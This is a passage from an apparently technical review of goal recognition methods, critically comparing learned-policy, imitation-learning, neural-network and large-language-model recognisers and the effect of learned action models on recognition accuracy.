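The alternative measure is the Z-score, which divides the difference between the observed action and the policy's average action by the policy's standard deviation. A deviation therefore counts for less in states where the policy varies a lot. But this also makes a badly trained policy with a large standard deviation look close to almost any action, whereas a likelihood would penalise it for spreading its probability so widely. In the robot-arm tests, the Z-score outperformed the Wasserstein distance only after about 150,000 episodes of training,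 which Nageris and colleagues attribute to the time the standard deviations take to settle.

The DRACO experiments cover 540 problems, some on a small grid and others with a simulated arm reaching for one of two to four targets. A learning algorithm other than DRACO's produced the runs to be recognised. On the grid, all methods were perfect once half the steps were visible. With 10 per cent visible, DRACO scored an F1 of 1.00 on the problems with two goals, against 0.75 for GRAQL and 0.67 for the planner.

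In Nageris and colleagues' tests on a grid with lava, the planner scored higher than DRACO at low observability. With 10 per cent of the steps visible, the planner's F1-score was 0.87 and DRACO's was 0.60. With 30 per cent visible, the scores were 1.00 and 0.90. These results conflict with the researchers' conclusion that DRACO dominates both other methods at low observability.

The perfect score on the problems with two goals is surprising, because a 10 per cent sample contains about one step, and the researchers calculated that an optimal actor may take six of its nine steps before its path reveals its goal. One possible explanation is that DRACO and the simulated actor tend to pick the same one of several equally short routes, since they were trained with related algorithms. In that case, the score would partly reflect this shared tendency, and the goal of an actor that favoured other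 routes would be harder to recognise.

DRACO was also more confident than its rivals. Nageris and colleagues measure confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities, divided by the highest, and DRACO averaged 71 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for GRAQL and 13 per cent for the planner. High confidence is useful only if accuracy is also high. On the lava grid at 10 per cent observability, DRACO's confidence was 81 per cent, which implies that its top goal had an average probability of at least 0.72, but that goal was correct in only six out of ten problems. The planner's confidence was lower, at 70 per cent, but it ranked the true goal first every time.

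For the arm, GRAQL had to divide space into cells. It scored lower than DRACO in most conditions, and its score did not improve when it was given more of the run. DRACO used 8 megabytes of storage, compared with about 3,200 for GRAQL, and trained in about 14 minutes, compared with more than 18 hours, though it had the advantage of a graphics processor. Recognition took about 0.1 seconds for both learned methods and 2 seconds for the planner.

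In later tests, DRACO's accuracy varied widely between environments. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared set of test problems with three to nine candidate goals each. After the first 30 per cent of a run, DRACO identified the right goal in 90 per cent of problems with the robot arm and all of those with a parking car, but in only 56 and 57 per cent of those in two mazes. With the whole run visible, it reached 87 per cent in both mazes. Its accuracy may be lower in practice, because the test software uses the same collection of trained agents to generate the observed runs and to support the recognisers, which may make the actor and model match more closely than they otherwise would.

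### Behavioural cloning and GAIL

Training in a simulator can teach a policy how to reach a goal, but not how a particular person prefers to reach it. If recordings of that person exist, imitation learning can train the policy to reflect that preference.

Behavioural cloning treats learning a policy as supervised learning. For each demonstrated state, the network predicts which action the demonstrator took, and training maximises the sum of log π_g(a | s) over all demonstrated steps. If the states are few enough to list, the solution is the observed frequency of each action in each state. For example, if a person starts nine of ten grocery trips by going north, the policy gives north a probability of 0.9. Cloning needs no simulator, reward or action model.

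Its weakness is that it learns nothing about states missing from the demonstrations. A robot that acts on a cloned policy can drift into such a state after a small mistake and then make larger ones. A recogniser is less exposed to this problem because it never carries out the policy, only checks it in the states the actor visits. The recogniser still has trouble if the actor takes a route that no demonstration covers.

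GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, compares whole patterns of behaviour instead. Like AIRL, it lets the policy practise in a simulator against a discriminator D. The ideal discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_demo(s, a) / (ρ_demo(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

where ρ is how often the demonstrations or the policy's own runs contain action a in state s. The policy earns more reward for steps with a high D, so it takes them more often, until D is 0.5 everywhere. Because the comparison includes which states the policy reaches, GAIL also learns to get back to the demonstrator's usual route after straying from it. The price is a simulator and a much longer training time.

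### GRAIL and the habitual route

GRAIL applies imitation learning to goal recognition. Elhadad and colleagues trained one policy per goal from demonstrations of that goal, with three versions of GRAIL that each use a different method: behavioral cloning, GAIL or AIRL. AIRL also learns a reward, but GRAIL uses only the policy. To score a run, GRAIL computes the mean squared difference between the observed actions and the actions each policy predicts, then picks the goal whose policy has the smallest mean.

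The walk past the park shows the benefit of knowing the actor's habits. With the earlier likelihoods for a first step east, 0.1 for the grocery and 0.5 for the workplace, the probability of the workplace was 0.83. A model based only on efficient walking gives east a likelihood of 0.5 for both destinations, so the probability of the workplace stays at 0.5. If the person sets off north, both models give the same result, since nobody goes north to reach a workplace in the south-east.

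Elhadad and colleagues built a version of this case on a 9-by-9 grid with two goals. Their simulated actor always went north and then east to the first goal, and east and then south to the second. After the first 20 to 40 per cent of a run, all three versions of GRAIL had an F1-score of 1.0. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, where guessing would give about 0.5.

The researchers attribute GRAQL's failure to its Q-functions, which give the early steps equal values for both goals. That can explain the failures on runs that start eastwards but not on those that start northwards, because going north is a detour on the way to the second goal. An exact shortest-path model would recognise the goal in all the northward runs and guess on the others, for a score of about 0.75. So GRAQL's score probably reflects poorly learned values as well as the assumption of optimality. By the paper's counts, both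 learners mostly went east first during training, so their values for going north may have been unreliable. Ignoring the habit may therefore lower the score in this test by closer to 0.25 than the 0.5 or more that the comparison with GRAQL suggests.

### Inefficient and optimal actors

In a second test on the grid, the actor kept to its path but made pointless turns on the spot before each action. A third test used optimal behaviour. This table shows some of the F1-scores.

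| Behaviour | Candidate goals | Share observed | GRAQL | GRAIL with cloning | GRAIL with GAIL | GRAIL with AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| | 4 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| | 4 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
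| | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With six goals and 30 per cent of the run visible, the pointless turns reduce GRAQL's score from 0.87 to 0.57. They do not lower the cloned policies' scores, because those policies learned from an actor that makes the same turns. With four goals and 30 per cent visible, cloning scores 1.0, compared with 0.81 for GRAQL.

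When the actor behaves optimally, the result reverses. Cloning scores below GRAQL in all nine combinations of goals and observability that Elhadad and colleagues tried, and the versions with GAIL and AIRL score above it only when there are six goals. If the assumption of optimality is correct, a few recordings add little, and a policy learned from them alone can be worse than one learned by extensive practice.

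Many of these differences are uncertain. For the inefficient actor with six goals and 10 per cent visible, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at 0.20 to 0.41 for GRAQL and 0.34 to 0.50 for cloning. The nine results for the optimal actor are consistent in direction, which is more convincing than any single result, but they are not independent because they all use the same actor and much the same goals.

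Elhadad and colleagues also compared GRAIL with DRACO on a robot arm with four possible targets, at 2 per cent observability. According to Shamir and colleagues, a run with this arm takes about 20 steps on average and always starts from the same position, so the recogniser probably saw little more than the first movement. GRAIL with cloning did best when the researchers added random noise to the actor's movements, leading DRACO by up to about 0.4 in F1-score. All three versions of GRAIL were also ahead without noise. However, GRAIL had learned from 150 runs per target by the same agent it had to recognise, while DRACO had learned by a different algorithm. The test therefore shows how useful data on the actor is, but much less about how the two methods would compare with equal information.

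Cloning was also faster, taking about 5 seconds per goal on the grid, compared with 60 for GAIL, 240 for AIRL and 300 for GRAQL. It needed seven recorded runs per goal, while GRAQL needed around 200,000 practice steps. However, someone has to obtain and label the recordings, which is much harder with recordings of people at home than with those of a simulated agent.

### How far the evidence goes

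The grid experiments used ten runs per goal, seven for training and three for testing. The researchers repeated the experiments with ten random seeds, which shows how much the results depend on chance in training but does not add a wider range of actors. The same artificial rule generated the habits in both the training and test runs, so a policy could succeed by memorising that rule. The tests do not include the variation of a real person, who may take the park route only in good weather or stop using it after moving house.

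The tests also do not show how much GRAIL gains from imitation itself. GRAQL and DRACO had no data on the actor, and the tests included no planner-based recogniser. A planner that assumed the actor disliked starting north or east, with the strength of that dislike fitted to the same seven runs, might have done as well on the habitual route.

Another limitation of GRAIL's score is that, as an average squared error, it ranks the goals but does not give calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, goals given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80 per cent of the time. Elhadad and colleagues mention calibrated probabilities as future work in their conference paper.

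Converting errors into probabilities with DRACO's softmin would not solve this. For the same step east, the grocery policy gives north 0.9 and east 0.1, so its squared error over the full set of action probabilities is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The workplace policy gives east and south 0.5 each, so its error is 0.5. A softmin turns these errors into a probability of 0.75 for the workplace, where Bayes' rule gives 0.83. If two more steps favour the workplace just as strongly, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.99, but the softmin stays at 0.75 because the average error has not changed. A robot that needs 95 per cent certainty before fetching a pan would therefore not fetch it, however many such steps it observed.

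Squared error can even rank the goals wrongly if the actor has two ways of doing something. Suppose an arm reaching for target A swings around an obstacle, half the time to the left (−1) and half the time to the right (+1). A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 0. For target B, the arm always moves slightly left, by −0.3. When the arm swings left by −1, the error is 1 for A and 0.49 for B, so the recogniser picks B, although the arm never swings that far when reaching for B. A recogniser that used the likelihood from a policy able to represent both movements would pick A.

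In the noisy tests with the robot arm, cloning and AIRL worked better with squared error as the score, while GAIL did clearly better with the Wasserstein distance. Part of the difference between the versions of GRAIL may therefore come from the score rather than from how they learned.

### Does recognition need the actor's rewards?

Zeng and colleagues learned rewards from people's journeys across a road network and computed policies from those rewards. Discussing this work, Amado and colleagues call the actor's rewards "redundant" for goal recognition because, in their view, recognising a goal only requires knowing what an actor with each goal would do.

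As long as nothing changes, learning the policy directly is sound, because the reward affects the answer only through the policy. It also avoids the question of which of the many compatible rewards is the true one. GRAIL's results fit this view. Its GAIL version, which leaves no usable reward, scored higher than its AIRL version in all 18 grid settings with optimal or inefficient actors, though often by only 0.02 to 0.04.

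But GRAQL still needs a reward, and it uses one chosen by its designers instead of the actor's own. In effect, this assumes that the actor cares only about reaching the goal quickly, and the habitual route shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. The claim of redundancy is much stronger for GRAIL because it learns its policies from the actor's behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues hold that methods based on rewards generalise better than those that learn only to predict behaviour. Their recogniser had to handle roads that closed during a journey. GRAQL could retrain in an updated simulator after a closure, but its new policies would still ignore the traveller's preferences. A cloned policy would preserve those preferences but keep predicting that the traveller would take the closed road. With a learned reward, the recogniser can in principle account for both the closure and the preferences,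 if the reward is accurate enough to plan with.

Sharing one reward across all goals, as Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model did across destinations, can also make better use of scarce recordings. GRAIL trains each goal's policy separately. With six goals and seven runs each, every policy learns from only seven of the 42 recordings and has to learn the agent's general preference for parks from those alone. Zeng and colleagues' method has the same drawback because it gives each destination its own weights.

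The disagreement therefore comes down to whether the environment stays the same between training and recognition, and whether there are enough recordings for every goal. A direct test would record actors in one environment, change it, and compare a recogniser that replans from a learned reward with one that uses copied policies. Zeng and colleagues changed the road network but did not include copied policies, which Elhadad and colleagues tested only in a fixed environment. AIRL would be convenient for this test because a single round of training produces both a policy to copy and a reward to replan with.

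## Neural networks that rank plans or predict the goal directly

GRAQL, DRACO and GRAIL model how an actor with each goal behaves and then compare the observed steps with each model. A neural network can instead evaluate the observed run as a whole, either ranking the explanations that a plan library allows or outputting a goal directly. Because it learns from runs with known goals, it can pick up habits that a planner would miss, as well as patterns that only reflect how the runs were produced.

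### Ranking the explanations from a plan library

Yappr lists the explanations that a hand-written plan library permits and assigns equal probabilities to every choice. Bisson and colleagues kept this way of listing explanations but trained a network to replace the equal probabilities.

Each explanation consists of one or more trees. Suppose the robot has seen a cook take the kettle. One explanation has "make tea" at the top, "heat water" and "steep the tea" below it, and "take kettle" and "switch on kettle" below "heat water". A recursive neural network turns this tree into a vector of 15 or 25 numbers, working from the bottom up:

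1. Each action or subtask at the bottom of the tree has its own vector, which the network learns during training.
2. The vector of a task higher up combines the vectors of its parts. Finished and unfinished parts have separate weights, so taking the kettle counts differently once the cook has done it. A third set of weights covers pairs of parts that the library requires in a fixed order.
3. At the top, the network combines the vectors of all the goals in the explanation, since a person may be pursuing several at once.

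For a task x, the second step is

h(x) = tanh(b + mean of W·h(finished part) + mean of U·h(unfinished part) + mean of V·[h(earlier part), h(later part)])

where W, U, V and b are learned weights, and the last mean runs over the ordered pairs. In one domain, a logistic function worked better than tanh. The finished vector h(η) for explanation η gives a score f(η) = σ(z·h(η)), where z is another learned vector and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

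P(η) = e^(f(η)) / Σ e^(f(η′))

In training, the network sees the correct explanation among randomly chosen wrong ones and adjusts its weights to make the correct one more probable.

The formula limits the probabilities the network can assign. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, no explanation can be more than e, or about 2.7, times as probable as another. With ten explanations, the best one can have a probability of at most about 0.23, however clear the evidence. The network can still rank explanations well, but a robot should not treat the network's probabilities as degrees of certainty.

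Bisson and colleagues tested the network in three simulated domains. The test error is the share of explanations that the network misjudged.

| Domain | Explanations used for training | Test error | Source of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster management | 50,275 | 0.101 | A planner |
| StarCraft, a strategy game | 70,900 | 0.052 | Random choices, all equally likely |
| Kitchen | 13,263 | 0.031 | Random choices, all equally likely |

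In a second test, the researchers measured how highly each recogniser ranked the true goal as a run unfolded. The network did best overall in all three domains, though its lead was smallest in the kitchen. Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method was ahead in the first 40 per cent of the StarCraft runs. The actor in StarCraft always had three goals, and neither the network nor Yappr could identify all three until the explanations contained them. In the kitchen, the planner sometimes failed to find a plan within five minutes. The researchers did not run it on disaster management because they had no action model for that domain.

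In two of the domains, the simulated actor had no preferences among its options, so these domains could not show the benefit of learning such preferences. Yappr's assumption of equal probabilities was correct there, as Bisson and colleagues acknowledge. The network's lead in those domains must have another cause. One possibility is that the test scored each goal by its single most probable explanation instead of adding up the probabilities of all its explanations, which would have handicapped Yappr. Disaster management is the only domain where the network could have learned real preferences, so its lead over Yappr there is the best evidence for the method.

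### Predicting a player's next goal

A network can also predict the goal without a plan library. In *Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games*, Min, Ha and colleagues (2014) predicted the goals of 137 eighth-grade students playing Crystal Island, an educational game about a disease outbreak at a research camp. The seven goals included talking to the camp's nurse and testing contaminated food. The game does not list them, so players discover them as they explore.

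The network received each action as 152 yes-or-no inputs: 19 for the type of action, 90 for the object or character involved, 39 for the place and 4 for progress in the story. The best version used the last five actions and the goals the player had already achieved. In training, each layer first learned, without using goal labels, to reconstruct its input from a copy with half of it blanked out at random. Then the whole network learned to predict goals from the labelled data, which contained 893 achieved goals with an average of 86.4 actions leading up to each.

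The network was 62.3 per cent accurate, according to NC State, the researchers' university. Always guessing the most common goal would have been 26.6 per cent accurate. The network also did significantly better than the previous best method, which used logical rules written by hand.

Min and colleagues labelled every action with the next goal the player achieved, so these figures measure how well that goal is predicted, which is slightly different from recognising what the player intended. If a student sets out for the laboratory but meets the cook on the way and stops to talk, all the steps towards the laboratory are labelled as pursuit of the cook. A recogniser that correctly inferred the student's plan would be scored as wrong on those steps.

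Min, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, switched to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier items. They found it significantly more accurate than the earlier methods. They say one of its advantages is that it avoids laborious feature design, but Bisson and colleagues criticize the 2014 network on this point because an expert still had to choose which properties of an action to feed in.

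### Networks against recognisers with action models

The game studies had no planner to compare with. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) made that comparison in five simulated domains: navigation, network intrusion, a kitchen, block-stacking and parcel delivery. The recognisers received only the beginning of each run.

For navigation, they trained separate networks for each map on about 100 paths to five fixed destinations. One network used an image of the map marked with the start, the goals and the observed positions, and two others used coordinates. The rival method compared the cost of reaching each goal from the walker's latest position with the cost from the start. The image network was the most accurate, and a simple network that used coordinates also beat the rival method. In the other four domains, a simple network trained on 1,000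 to 3,000 examples beat Ramírez and Geffner's method almost every time. It ran in about a millisecond, whereas the optimal planner took minutes and sometimes hours.

Maynard and colleagues suspect that the networks outperformed the cost-based method by learning a quirk of the data. When several routes to a goal were equally short, the program that generated the paths tended to choose the same one. The networks could learn this preference, while the cost-based method treated all the short routes alike. The researchers argue that this is a strength, since people also tend to stick to one route. That is plausible, as in the example of the walk past the park, but the experiment involved no people. It shows that a network can learn the path generator's preference when the same program produces both the training and the test runs.

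A network trained on many maps at once did much worse. Early in a path, its accuracy was close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five goals. It improved only when the walker was nearly at the destination.

Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020), in *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, gave their learners even less information, since each action was an arbitrary label with no description of what it does. They trained an LSTM network and XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They compared both with a landmark recogniser, which favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already achieved. Each setting had 2,000 to 10,000 training runs, and each test had 100 runs. This table gives the accuracy in per cent with 10 and 70 per cent of the run observed.

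| Setting | Landmarks, 10% / 70% | XGBoost, 10% / 70% | LSTM, 10% / 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking, 2 goals | 69 / 86 | 79 / 96 | 79 / 79 |
| Block-stacking, 5 goals | 23 / 64 | 41 / 64 | 12 / 78 |
| Parcel delivery, 10 goals | 10 / 69 | 14 / 47 | 12 / 49 |
| Grid with locked doors, 10 goals | 0 / 0 | 15 / 59 | 5 / 21 |
| Bank customers, 2 goals | could not run | 100 / 100 | 80 / 80 |
| Bank customers, 10 goals | could not run | 12 / 74 | 10 / 9 |

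Parcel delivery with ten goals is the clearest case in which learning made recognition worse. The packages started in random places and the actor could deliver them in many orders, so the test runs rarely resembled the training runs. This did not matter for the landmark recogniser, which used a model of what each action achieved. More training and a larger network barely helped the LSTM.

In the bank example, by contrast, customers who wanted to buy a house always opened a savings account first, although the account played no part in the purchase. An action model would not link the two, but XGBoost learned the connection and identified the goal from the first tenth of the run. The researchers planted this clue themselves, so the result shows that XGBoost can use such clues, but not how often they occur in real behaviour.

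The table's other rows are less informative. In the two settings with only two goals, one goal occurred in about 80 per cent of the runs, and the LSTM did little more than predict that goal every time, even when the savings account revealed the correct one. Borrajo and colleagues had not tuned the LSTM to the data, so a better-trained one might have been more accurate. The landmark recogniser scored zero on the grid, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it returned no usable answer. The researchers explain that this domain has no informative landmarks, and a recogniser that compares plan costs could have worked there.

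### Predicting the facts that make up a goal

The networks of Maynard and Borrajo have one output for each goal, so a new list of goals requires a new network. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRNet, which has one output for each fact that could be part of a goal. With 22 blocks, there are 506 such facts: 462 of the form "C is on B", 22 of the form "C is on the table" and 22 of the form "nothing is on C".

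GRNet takes only the names of the observed actions as input. It converts each name into a learned vector, reads the vectors with an LSTM, and uses an attention mechanism to weight the actions by how informative they are. For each fact, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the fact is to be part of the goal. To choose among candidate goals, GRNet adds up the outputs for the facts in each goal.

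In an example from the paper, the actor picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. The network gives "C is on B" a value of 1.000 and "F is on C" 0.017. A goal made up of these two facts therefore scores 1.017. A rival goal, with G on H and H on F, scores 0.003.

Adding up GRNet's outputs favours goals with more facts. If the candidates are "soup" and "soup and salad", the second goal's extra fact always adds to its score, so soup alone can never score highest. Dividing by the number of facts would not solve this, since soup alone would then score higher whenever the salad was less certain than the soup.

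Chiari and colleagues trained one network for each of six planning domains, with 55,000 examples per domain. One planner generated the training runs and a different planner generated the test runs, which makes it harder for the network to succeed by learning one planner's quirks. The comparison was again with a landmark recogniser. The researchers also tested a hybrid that rescales the scores from both systems and adds them. These are the average accuracies over the six domains, in per cent:

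| Share of actions observed | Landmarks | GRNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 38 | 46 |
| 30% | 51 | 66 | 76 |
| 50% | 68 | 80 | 88 |
| 70% | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| 100% | 93 | 94 | 98 |

The hybrid outperformed both of its parts in every domain at every level. The two systems must therefore make different mistakes, and learning from examples adds information to an action model even when the model is correct. GRNet was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per problem compared with 1.16.

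GRNet's advantage depends on the amount of training data. With only 11,000 training examples in a satellite-scheduling domain, its accuracy stayed below 40 per cent even when it was given 70 per cent of the actions. The landmark recogniser, which needs no examples, reached 92 per cent under the same conditions. Doubling the full training set to 110,000 examples brought only a small improvement. In *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Olivato, Chiari and colleagues call the need for large training sets the main disadvantage of such networks compared with planning.

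Chiari and colleagues used a planner to generate GRNet's 55,000 labelled training examples, since nobody has that many labelled recordings of one household. The planner needs a hand-written action model. GRNet does not use this model during recognition, but in this experiment it could not have been trained without the model, and it learned the planner's behaviour.

GRNet also had trouble with very similar candidate goals. On an older and smaller set of satellite problems, with 70 per cent of the actions observed, it scored 84.5 per cent and the landmark recogniser scored 93.4. The hybrid scored 88.1, so adding the network lowered the landmark recogniser's score.

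### Feeding planner costs to a network

The hybrid of GRNet and landmarks combines two finished answers. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, combined the approaches earlier in the process, by using plan costs as the network's input. After each step from state sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, a planner computes how much closer the actor has come to each goal g:

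c(sₜ₋₁, g) − c(sₜ, g)

Here c(s, g) is the cost of an optimal plan from state s to goal g. If a pedestrian's step shortens the way to a shop from 12 to 11 and lengthens the way to a side street from 8 to 9, the inputs are +1 for the shop and −1 for the side street. An LSTM processes these numbers step by step and outputs a probability for each goal.

Adding up the progress made at each step gives c(s₀, g) − c(sₜ, g), the total progress towards g, which the cost-based method in Maynard and colleagues' comparison relies on. That method therefore gives every step equal weight, whereas the network can learn to give recent steps more weight. If someone walks away from the shop and then turns back towards it, total progress may be zero even though the last few steps clearly point to the shop.

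Duhamel and colleagues tested the method on video recordings of people in a shopping street. They trained on 391 paths and tested on 98, with five possible destinations. The network with cost inputs was more accurate than both the cost-based method and an LSTM that received only coordinates. A version that used straight-line distances instead of plan costs, and so needed no planner, also beat both. With 98 test paths, a lead of a few percentage points could be due to chance, but this is one of the few comparisons that use data from real people.

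The researchers also trained the networks on simulated maps and tested them on unseen ones. On 16 by 16 grids, the version with plan costs was the most accurate. The version with straight-line distances did worse than the cost-based method, probably because those distances ignore walls. On larger grids, the version with straight-line distances did best. The plan-cost network could not handle the longer inputs at 64 by 64, and the researchers lacked the computing power to train it at 128 by 128.

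When Duhamel and colleagues deliberately corrupted the step costs in the planner's model, the network lost less accuracy than the cost-based method because it had learned from training examples how much to rely on the costs. A network can thus compensate for some errors in a hand-written model if its training examples reflect those errors.

In *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition*, Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2024) combined machine learning with classical planning. They reported that the combination needed less computation and was more accurate, especially on complex problems.

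### Pre-trained networks for planning domains

*Deep Learning approaches to Goal Recognition* (Serina, 2025), a summary of doctoral research, describes two successors to GRNet. The first uses BERT, a type of network that Google developed for text. Serina trained it to fill in missing actions in plans, much as the original BERT was trained on missing words. This stage needs plans but no goal labels. He then trained it to predict the facts in the goal from the start state and some of the actions. It improved on the state of the art by 8 per cent in depots, 9 per cent in driverlog and 4 per cent in zenotravel.

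The second system, CLERNet, updates its prediction after every action. Early in a run, the actor may not yet have done anything towards some parts of the goal, so it is unclear what the correct prediction should be. Serina took the training labels from causal links, which record which action supplies a fact that a later action or the goal needs. For example, filling a kettle supplies the water for tea but does nothing for the toast. These links come from an action model, so training depends on planning knowledge. *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this knowledge to design the training data as part of the method.

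Serina scored CLERNet on how often its predictions were correct and on how much of the action sequence they stayed correct for, through to the end. If its predictions after each of four actions are right, wrong, right and right, it scores three quarters on the first measure and one half on the second. On average, CLERNet improved on the state of the art by 3 per cent on the first measure and 5 per cent on the second. Readers cannot tell from the summary how accurate the systems are, because it does not give the underlying scores.

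### Large language models without special training

Large language models have already learned from text about kitchens, deliveries and block-stacking puzzles. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can recognise goals without further training or examples. They compared a landmark recogniser with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B.

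Each prompt contained a full action model with preconditions and effects, the start state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The models therefore did not have to know the domain beforehand, but an expert still had to write the action model. The four domains were block-stacking, a simple campus domain with two candidate goals, truck deliveries, and robots working at a dock. The table gives percentages averaged over all problems. The first figure is the share of problems in which the returned goals included the true one, and the second is precision.

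| Recogniser | 10% observed | 50% observed | 100% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45 / 39 | 69 / 64 | 99 / 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 / 28 | 77 / 54 | 97 / 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 / 15 | 45 / 32 | 79 / 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 / 16 | 36 / 23 | 45 / 32 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 / 3 | 7 / 6 | 25 / 24 |

With few actions visible, GPT-OSS included the true goal more often than the landmark recogniser, but it returned an average of 4.9 goals per problem, against the recogniser's 1.3, and its precision was lower. With the whole run visible, its precision was slightly higher than the recogniser's. GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence. On the dock problems, it found the true goal only a quarter of the time even after seeing all the actions, about 52 per run. Qwen often returned nothing.

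Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they integrate evidence, and that GPT-4o relies mostly on prior assumptions about the domain. The amount of reasoning may explain much of this difference. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that does not reason before answering had to give scores without first working through the problem. GPT-OSS produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, far more than the requested answer needs, while GPT-4o produced about 900 and GPT-5.4 about 1,200. Letting GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 reason first might have changed the ranking, and the researchers name this as the next experiment.

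The prompt also omitted that the list of observed actions could have gaps. Some models detected that an action's preconditions did not hold and did not go on to infer a goal. Qwen labeled one sequence impossible, and GPT-OSS once gave all the goals equal scores for this reason. The results with partial observations may therefore understate what the models can do. They also date from when GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model, so they are weak evidence about its successors.

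### What direct predictors give up

A network that outputs a goal has no separate decision model. It directly learns P(g | Ω), the probability of a goal given the observations, which combines how common each goal is, how the actor chooses and what actions do. Of these, only the first is easy to correct for when it changes. Suppose 80 per cent of the training runs were for pancakes and 20 per cent for soup, and the network gives pancakes a probability of 0.9. For a household that makes both equally often, dividing each goal's probability by its share of the training runs and rescaling gives pancakes (0.9 / 0.8) / (0.9 / 0.8 + 0.1 / 0.2), or about 0.69. This works only if the network's probabilities are calibrated. If someone rearranges the cupboards, no such correction exists, because the network learned the cook's preferences and the position of the pans together.

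Without a decision model, a robot can also do less with the recognized goal. A policy for making soup predicts where the cook will go next, so the robot can stay out of the way, which it can't do from a network's output of "soup" alone. Bisson and colleagues' method keeps more of this information because each explanation includes the steps still to come.

Reuse in other domains is also limited, to varying degrees. Maynard's single-map networks work for one map and five destinations. GRNet accepts any candidate goal made up of facts it covers, but only within one domain, and it cannot process actions that were absent from its training. Duhamel and colleagues' network can move to a new map because its inputs describe progress towards a goal instead of places. The language models are the most flexible, but like a planner, they need a new action model for each domain, which is supplied in the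 prompt.

Finally, neural networks make the reasons for an answer harder to check. A planner returns plans whose costs a person can compare. Bisson's network returns a readable explanation but doesn't show why it scored higher than another. GRNet can show which facts it predicts, such as C on B, but not why it predicts them. Maynard and colleagues acknowledge that extracting a meaningful explanation from a neural network remains difficult, and see this as a reason to pursue hybrids.

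The reasons a language model gives may have little to do with its answer. In one block-stacking problem, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. In another, it named the facts that distinguished the candidates but then gave every candidate the same score. It also tended to favour the first goal in the list. Shuffling the list and asking again is a more reliable test for this bias than reading the explanation.

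## Learned action models and the recognition errors they cause

A recogniser can learn only the action model from data and keep the rest of the planner-based method, instead of learning to predict the goal directly. The planner then computes plan costs from the learned preconditions and effects.

Data for learning an action model are easier to collect than labelled demonstrations. The model describes the effects of an action, such as opening a cupboard, regardless of who performs it, so the recordings need no goal labels and can come from other people or from a robot trying actions at random. Learning a policy for each goal requires no explicit action model but does require practice or recordings for every goal. However, the planner uses the learned action model as if it were correct, so any mistake in the model can distort the plan costs.

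### From recorded transitions to an action model

A transition consists of the state before an action, the action and the state after it. If states are lists of facts, a program can learn the action model by comparing the states before and after each action. Any fact that changed is an effect of the action, and any fact that was true before the action every time may be a precondition. Suppose a robot has recorded a cook switching on the kettle ten times. The water became hot each time, so the program lists hot water as an effect. The kettle was full each time, so it lists a full kettle as a precondition. If the radio was also playing each time, the program lists "radio on" as another precondition, and can remove it only after a recording in which the cook switches on the kettle with the radio off.

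Such a mistake harms recognition when it changes the costs for some goals more than for others. Suppose the robot sees the cook fill the kettle, either to make tea or to water the plants. Making tea costs 4 with the kettle and 5 with the microwave, while watering the plants costs the same with the kettle as with the watering can. With β = 1, Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula gives likelihoods of 0.73 for tea and 0.5 for the plants, so with equal priors the probability of tea is 0.59. Now suppose the learned model requires the radio to be on, and walking over to switch it on adds two actions. Making tea with the kettle then costs 6, so the likelihood for tea falls to 0.27 and its probability to 0.35.

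Every plan from this faulty model would still work in the real kitchen, since playing the radio does no harm. Checking whether the model's plans succeed would therefore miss an error that makes the recogniser choose the wrong goal.

When states are positions and speeds instead of facts, a neural network can serve as the action model. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and training reduces the difference between its predictions and the recorded next states.

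### The same recognisers with true and learned dynamics

*Online Probabilistic Goal Recognition over Nominal Models* (Pereira, Vered and colleagues, 2019) measures how much recognition worsens when such a network replaces the true action model. "Nominal model" is a control engineering term for an estimated model of a system. The experiments simulate a particle moving along a line, one vehicle on a plane and two vehicles on a plane. The state consists of positions and velocities, the actions are accelerations, and the true next state is a linear function of the current state and action.

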